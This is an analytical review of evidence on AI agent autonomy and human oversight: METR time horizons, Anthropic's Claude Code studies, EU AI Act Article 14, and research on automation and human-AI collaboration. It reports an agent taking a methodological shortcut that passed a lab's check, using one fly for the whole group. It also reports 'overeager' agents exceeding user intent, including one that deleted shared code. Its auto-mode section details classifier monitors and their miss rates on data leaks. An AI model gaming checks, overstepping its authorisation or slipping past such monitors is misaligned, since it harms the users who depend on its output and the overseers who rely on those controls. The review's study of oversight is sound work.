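The best-known evidence that agents can work alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by its time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

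1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The chance falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

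Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent runs for two hours.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent may always succeed at some and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. With results like these, a user who kept rerunning the agent could eventually solve about two-thirds of the tasks, but the remaining third would need a better model or some help.

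Horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

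The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and it was running out of such tasks for the best models. Cotra adds that the figures for how long people take on long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

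In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These are press figures, and it is still difficult to estimate how long a person would need for such long tasks.

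METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, and they did much worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

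The most important limit of the time horizon in the dispute about interruption is that it measures work done without human help, so it cannot show whether help would add anything. A model that completes half of a set of 12-hour tasks alone might complete 55% or 95% of them if a person made one remark halfway through each task, and its time horizon would be the same in either case.

METR's standard tasks also leave a person unusually little to add. They are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so that they are fair to agents and to people new to the work. METR acknowledges that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. Its tasks therefore exclude most of what Thinking Machines Lab, drawing on Hayek, describes as knowledge that only the user has. A long horizon is good evidence that agents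 can work alone on tasks of that kind, such as a programming job with thorough tests, but much weaker evidence that they can merge customer records alone when the difficulty is a fact that nobody wrote down.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents completed research tasks at the company on their own. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks worth four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

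On these figures, an agent had a roughly even chance of completing tasks of a few hours, while press reports on METR's update put that point at about a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons lead people to greatly overestimate how long a real research task an agent can complete. The two sets of figures come from different tasks and different ways of judging success, so the exact ratio means little. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar shortfall at the research institute Epoch AI, where none of the six models tested on the institute's own tasks met the standard it expects of an employee.

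These results count against leaving agents alone with such work today, though success on OpenAI's tasks roughly doubled in seven months. They don't show that interruptions would have made the failed runs succeed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes slightly more direct evidence from a METR investigation, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and that much of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

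### How people supervise Claude Code in practice

Supporters of autonomy can also point to what experienced users choose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and agents other companies built on Anthropic's models.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then declined somewhat.

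Users changed how they supervised as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic explains the combination as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on it as they gain experience. Even so, experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

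The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, the most common reason, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. This appeals to supporters of autonomy because the person can leave until the agent needs them. But an agent can ask only about what it recognises as uncertain. If it takes a shared phone number as proof that two customers are the same person, it has no reason to ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

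Users' reasons for interrupting give more support to the case for human intervention. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections, the kind of knowledge that Thinking Machines Lab says people cannot fully provide in advance. Another 5% changed the requirements partway through. But 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, problems that better models might fix.

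Anthropic draws the stronger conclusion from the study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It gives three reasons. First, the longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, so the growth probably came from something other than capability, such as users' trust or product improvements. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Third, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code last roughly 42 minutes.

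The third reason is the weakest, as Anthropic partly concedes by saying that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The five hours is the time a person would need, and agents typically work several times faster. An agent seven times as fast would finish the same task in about 43 minutes, and the overhang would disappear. Users also have good reason to avoid tasks at which the agent fails half the time. The staff figures are more persuasive, but Anthropic released better models during those months, so people may have intervened less because less went wrong. That would be a good reason to give a new model more freedom, but it wouldn't show that people had restricted the old one unnecessarily.

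Anthropic let users choose their own tasks and settings instead of assigning some to approve every action and others to let the agent run, so the study can't show which arrangement works better. The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have left long before their 750th session.

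The rise in interruptions also has several possible explanations. Anthropic interprets it as active monitoring, but mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. A turn that runs without approval prompts may also contain more actions, which gives users more occasions to interrupt. The count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed and interruptions that came too late.

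Agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That explains why people are less involved in complex work, but it doesn't make their lower involvement safe. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that amounts to about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in the sample.

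Almost half of those actions were in software engineering, where people can test and compare an agent's work before releasing it. Anthropic expects that people may be slower to let agents work on their own in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Approval fatigue and auto mode

The argument about attention challenges human oversight most directly. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and repeatedly approving them leads to approval fatigue over time. Some users turn the prompts off to avoid this, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

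The 93% figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, because attentive users would also have accepted most of the actions if most were harmless. To measure fatigue, one would need to know how often users accept an action they would have refused after reading it carefully, and Anthropic doesn't report this. The figure does show that most prompts stopped the agent without changing what it did, since users accepted about 13 for every one they refused.

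In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without review. Most other actions, including commands and anything that sends data elsewhere, first go through a quick check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. The classifier judges both what the action would do and whether the user authorised it.

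When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so the user doesn't have to step in. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and brings in the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user wanted. In one past incident of this kind at the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code.

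| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes long unattended runs practical. In a run with 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 85, and the two together about four. But the second stage lets through more of the dangerous actions, so Anthropic has accepted some extra risk in exchange for blocking fewer harmless ones.

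The 17% represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so mistakes that nobody noticed are missing. At least some of these employees were still reading their prompts closely enough to refuse a bad action, which is slight evidence against the most pessimistic view of approval fatigue.

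Whether the classifier is better than a person depends on how carefully that person would have reviewed each action. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. It does not present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 52 actions would have been caught by a tired person who approves nearly everything, which is the comparison that would answer the question for most users.

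Auto mode also replaces only part of what a supervisor contributes. In the customer-records example, the classifier could stop the agent from sending the phone numbers to an outside service that the user had never mentioned. But the user did ask the agent to merge rows, so a merge that combines a mother with her son looks just as authorised as a correct one. Catching that mistake takes knowledge that the user would have brought as a collaborator and that the classifier can't supply.

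Anthropic concludes from the autonomy study that governments should not require a person to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It proposes that rules focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene. This is harder to check than whether someone clicked "approve", and users have little reason to stay in that position when an agent works well unattended.

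## Human oversight as a legal duty, and the case against relying on it

The European Union has already passed a law similar to Anthropic's proposal that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. Critics of such rules mostly accept that people should be able to stop a system, but they doubt that people will use this power well enough to be relied on. They also worry about what happens when a company or a government relies on them anyway.

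### What Article 14 requires

The case for such a law is that a provider cannot test a system in every situation it will meet, and a person on the spot may notice what the tests missed. According to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 14*, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, so the legislators added it as a supplement to those requirements.

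The provider has to deliver the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected behaviour.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when there are signs that it is wrong.
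3. Interpret the system's output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

To halt in a "safe state", a system needs more than a working stop button. If the user stops the agent in the customer-records example partway through a merge, it may have deleted one row before it finished copying the data into the other. A safe state would mean that every merge is either complete or undone and that the original rows still exist somewhere. The provider has to build this into the system in advance.

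The clause on automation bias is weaker because it concerns whether supervisors can remain aware of the bias, and people can know about a bias and still have it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier also describe the law as unevenly dividing responsibility for reducing the bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that put a system to use.

For most systems, Article 14 would allow a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which puts those people in the loop. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second confirmation for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

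None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
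- 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that the Omnibus removes machines from the full high-risk regime, but the European Commission must write the same requirements into the machinery rules.

The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A provider who follows those standards will be legally presumed to have met its obligations. Article 14 does not define "effectively", so what counts as proof of effective oversight will depend largely on the standards.

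Most of what people now ask office and coding agents to do probably falls outside Article 14. Ranking job applicants would fall under one of the listed fields, but merging customer records doesn't obviously fall under any of them. The critics' arguments apply to both tasks, because they concern any arrangement that depends on a supervisor.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument against relying on human oversight. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, long before AI agents existed. In those plants, a computer ran normal operations and an operator took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement undermines the operator it depends on.

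Her argument begins with the designer, who regards people as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone would perform them. These tasks amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. After years of only watching an automated plant, an experienced operator may control it like a beginner. They also have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual.

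An operator needs to understand the process as well as control it. This understanding develops through use and feedback, which classroom teaching alone doesn't replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Even an expert needs to know what the process is doing now. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. When an alarm suddenly calls an operator to an automated plant, they don't have that time and must act on very little information.

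Bainbridge considered it impossible for even a highly motivated person to keep monitoring for rare faults for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The last step in the argument is that the operator cannot check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it has little reason to trust the operator's judgement of the computer. Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone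 who is in on-line control".

Much of this applies to the customer-records example. An employee who merged records by hand would soon come across a family with one phone number and remember it. A successor who has only watched agents do the merging might never learn that families share numbers. The last step applies less well. The agent compares rows much faster than the user, but it is no better at knowing who is related to whom, so the user's judgement still adds something. Bainbridge's argument is therefore weaker where the person knows something the machine doesn't than where the machine is better at the whole decision.

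She did not conclude that plants should do without people. Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and what it costs to stop:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- If the process can wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If the failure takes only seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

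Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a control system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For AI agents, that would mean giving up some of the speed that makes people want to delegate to them. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

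### False security and misplaced blame

Bainbridge's argument leaves open whether a poor supervisor is better than none. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that requiring supervision can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws: the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.

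Suppose a court system wants to use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and critics show that its scores are often wrong. An oversight policy lets officials reply that a judge always makes the final decision, instead of having to defend the scores. If judges then follow the scores nearly every time, the policy has shielded the software from criticism while doing little to protect defendants.

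Green discusses a real case of this kind, *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores on the understanding that they would use their own discretion. He also discusses Detroit, where officials blamed poor police work after facial recognition software contributed to a wrongful arrest. In his view, an oversight policy gives agencies false confidence in an algorithm and later lets them and its vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

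Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that people can carry out the oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The second flaw Green identifies causes harm only if the promise of oversight leads an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected, or to stop improving one. This is a plausible claim about politics, though it may be truer of some agencies than of others. A survey of policies can't establish it, because such a survey can show what the policies assume about people but not what agencies would have done without them.

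In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined how people assign blame after an accident. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the person takes the damage and protects the technology's reputation. Elish mentions the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, then faced possible criminal charges.

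Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

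Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse, but argues that the newspapers left out other people who had at least as much control. Designers had built a control room that misinformed the operators, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe.

The operators at Three Mile Island did harm by overriding an automatic system, which is a power that Article 14 requires. The accident also shows that a system can stop without reaching a safe state, since the reactor had shut down within seconds but still needed cooling. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. But her argument applies even to supervisors who catch most failures, because someone will have to answer for the rest, and the supervisor is the person closest at hand.

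### Four conditions for overseeing an agent

Passi and Singh apply these concerns to AI agents. They think that agents will always need human oversight, because agents will keep failing, but they reject the idea that putting a person next to a system is enough. They name four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work.
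- Observation: the user can see what the agent is doing and make sense of it.
- Control: the user can direct the agent's work, for example by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions.
- Timely intervention: the user can pause, redirect or reverse the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. But in the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers focused on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a record of the agent's actions that users can follow.

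Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its results were close enough to the correct values to pass the laboratory's test. But when the researchers reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to stand in for the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

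Anyone who looked only at the results would have missed the shortcut. The researchers knew the correct method and could have rerun the task, but they saw no reason to in the output. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer.

Showing the user everything doesn't solve the problem, because there can be too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a team of five agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh recommend that developers pick out the few cues that reveal a serious problem.

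The laboratory's lead researcher had a cue of this kind for a task about how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn, and he could see at a glance whether they did. But such a cue reveals only some kinds of error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of video. The graph still looks plausible even though each label describes the wrong moment.

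The researchers examined most runs after they had finished, on test tasks rather than live work, and Passi and Singh don't report how often such failures occurred. The fieldwork is therefore better evidence of how a bad result can look good than of how well people intervene while an agent works.

All four conditions can fail in the customer-records example:

| Condition | What the user needs | How it can fail |
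|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To realise that the agent treats a shared phone number as proof of a duplicate, and that this is wrong for families | The user knows that families share numbers but hasn't connected this with the agent's rule |
| Observation | A display that makes doubtful merges stand out | The log lists row numbers, so a mother and her son look like any other pair |
| Control | A way to change the rule or suspend deletions partway through | The agent has started one program over the whole table, and the program takes no new instructions |
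| Timely intervention | Time to act while the original rows still exist and before the company sends an invoice to the wrong person | The user reads the log after the run |

Suppose the merge takes an hour and runs in 50 batches of 200 merges each. The user then has 72 seconds per batch, or about a third of a second per merge, which is far too little time to check them. If the display shows only merges between people with different first names, and each batch has five of these, the user has about 14 seconds for each, which might be enough. But a user who thought of comparing first names would probably have included that check in the instructions. The cue is most useful if it comes from someone who has seen many such merges go wrong, such as the company that sells the agent.

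### What the replies leave standing

That example supports the first reply to the critics, that a legal duty can force providers to build better tools for supervisors. Passi and Singh themselves say that the market often rewards agents that finish a job smoothly over agents whose work is easy to inspect. A legal duty gives providers a reason to make work inspectable anyway. Article 14 also includes much of what the four conditions require, since supervisors must be able to understand, monitor and interpret a system as well as stop it. A provider that supplied only a stop button would not comply. Similarly, one of the central recommendations of the official investigation into Three Mile Island was to pay more attention to how control rooms present information.

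Better tools weaken much of the argument about observation. They do less to weaken Bainbridge's argument about practice, because a display doesn't give anyone experience of doing the work. She even wondered whether operators might learn less about a process if a display made it so clear that they never had to think about it. Supervisors also need enough time and the authority to halt a profitable process, which depend on the deployer rather than the provider. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a competent person may still miss things when watching 20 agents.

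Green's demand for evidence also still applies. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require providers to test whether supervisors actually catch faults. The coming standards could require such tests, for instance by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many people notice them. If the standards only list required interface features, a provider could comply and still sell a system that nobody can supervise in practice.

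The second reply is that weak oversight is better than none. Green's own paper describes child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" to verify everything a computer does, but a person who can't do that may still catch an obvious blunder. If a supervisor stops three of an agent's ten harmful errors, seven cause harm instead of ten.

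This is a good answer to the claim that supervision is useless, but not to Green's second flaw. Suppose the company would have given the agent 100 jobs without a supervisor, but gives it 200 because there is one. At the same error rate, the agent makes 20 harmful errors. The supervisor stops six, and 14 people suffer harm. A supervisor who catches 30% of errors reduces total harm only if their presence increases use of the agent by less than about 43%. So the value of weak oversight depends on how many errors the supervisor catches and how much more people trust the system because it is supervised.

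Elish's concern also applies, since the supervisor may take the blame for the 14 errors that got through. Passi and Singh want supervision to be a recognised part of someone's job, with time set aside for it. They also recommend that deployers decide before adopting an agent what counts as an incident, who can halt the agent or revoke its access, and who can demand its records. With those records, an investigator could at least find out whether the supervisor had a realistic chance to prevent the harm.

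## Does feedback during a task improve the result?

People steer agents to prevent harm, but also because they expect better work. Testing whether steering improves the work takes three measurements on the same task: how well the person and the agent do together, how well the agent does alone, and how well the person does alone. Many studies don't measure how well the agent does alone. They find that people do better with AI than without it, but the agent might have done just as well, or better, without the person.

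In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time, which was much better than people alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) discuss this experiment in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They call a gain over the person alone "human augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for a combination that beats both the person and the AI.

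In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose that a company should keep a person and an agent working together only if their joint score, averaged over the company's tasks, beats both the person's score alone and the agent's score alone by more than the improvement the company requires. None of the six clinical settings they reanalysed met this standard, because clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. A coding benchmark designed for collaboration did meet it.

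It makes sense to count the person's time when setting the improvement required over the agent alone. Suppose an agent gets 97% of the customer merges right alone, and an hour of steering raises this to 98%. Feedback during the task is worthwhile only if the extra point justifies the hour and the user couldn't achieve more by using that hour differently, such as by writing a fuller briefing or checking the finished table.

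### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23, which is a small effect by the usual conventions.

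The combination fell short by 0.27 when people had to choose from fixed options and came out ahead by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 of the 370 results and is compatible with no gain.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In a bird identification task, for example, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

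If this applied to agents, feedback would go from improving results to worsening them as agents became better than their users at the task. But these experiments predate today's agents, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. When a person steers an agent, the agent does the work and the person contributes to part of it. A user can be worse than the agent at matching 50,000 rows and still know better who is related to whom. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

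The same researchers have since published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update limited to generative AI in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers and 1,955 results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but only 171 of the results, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI fell short of either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the researchers left out the outlying experiments.

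So the shortfall persisted when generative AI replaced older systems. The update also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, which is closer to how people use agents. But the researchers call that analysis exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers at each stage of their automated process. They also included studies of any generative AI, even a chatbot that answers one question, so the averages are weak evidence about correcting an agent halfway through an hour-long job.

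### Experiments with simulated users

Most experiments on steering agents use another language model to play the user, because paying people to take part in hundreds of long tasks is expensive. In 2025, Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI this way on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require browsing the web, reading files and running code. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One simulated user ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. Another also ran on GPT-4o, but it had a human-written plan for each question and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

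| | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| With a user on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user who had a human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

These results suggest that a little help can improve the result a lot, and that knowledge of the task can matter more than greater intelligence. Mozannar and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time, while the simulated one had to wait for the agent to ask.

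However, much of the improvement didn't come from help during the task. The simulated user with the human-written plan raised the number of correct answers by about 35, but the agent asked for help on only about 16 questions. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, more than half of the improvement must have come from something else. It may have come from the user's comments on the agent's plan before the work began, or from the final answers the user supplied on 18% of the questions, when the agent gave none. The human-written plan often contained the correct answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the user already knowing it.

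The experiment also shows why the person's time has to be counted as well as accuracy. People score about 92% on GAIA without an agent, so even the best combination was far less accurate than a person alone. Its only possible advantage is saving the person time, which an experiment with a simulated user can't measure.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 397 tasks in areas such as customer service, coding and research. Each model worked alone and then as an equal partner of a simulated user. Partnership raised the completion rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while the small model Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing because it couldn't use the information the user supplied. So the value of feedback can rise with capability at first, even if it falls later when the model needs less help.

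The benefit came partly from the design of the tasks, which Wu and colleagues had adapted so that the user often held information the agent lacked or had to authorise an action. They also tested GPT-4.1 with a user who volunteered relevant information at a fixed point instead of mainly reacting to the agent. In coding, the agent completed 39.1% of tasks alone, 52.2% in an equal partnership and 63.5% when the user volunteered information. In research, the figures were 13.3%, 66.7% and 70%. This suggests that a good part of the benefit came from facts the user could have put into one message. Volunteering information didn't always help, though. It led to success on 27 tasks that the equal partnership had failed, but to failure on 13 that the partnership had completed.

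### Measuring what each round of feedback adds

A single success rate doesn't show whether the user's fifth comment was as useful as the first. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, propose plotting the quality of the work against the user's effort, which they call collaborative effort scaling. They derive three measures from the curve, each averaged over many tasks:

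- Overall utility is the quality of the best version the agent produces in any round.
- Refinement gain is the quality of that best version minus the quality of the first substantial draft.
- Usability drop is the quality lost if the user gives up after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress, compared with continuing to the end.

The last measure matters because a simulated user that keeps going can hide a problem that would make a real user quit. An agent might produce an excellent plan in round 12, but few people will still be there if rounds 3 to 11 brought no progress.

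Shen and colleagues tried the measures on travel planning. The simulated user knew the traveller's preferences, and plans were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they met those preferences and common-sense requirements. The number of rounds served as a rough measure of effort. Quality stopped improving after about five rounds for every agent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.617 alone. With the user, its first draft scored 0.643 and its final plan 0.672, so about half of the improvement over working alone came with the first draft. GPT-4o did worse with the user, scoring 0.479 on its final plan compared with 0.518 alone, partly because it tended to get stuck in loops.

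The researchers tested four models with two ways of organising the collaboration. In five of the eight combinations, the final plan scored slightly lower than the first draft. The refinement gain doesn't show this because it uses the best version from any round and so can't be negative. To get that gain, a real user would have to recognise the best version when it appeared and stop there. The paper's claim that collaboration "consistently outperforms fully autonomous baselines" is therefore stronger than its results support.

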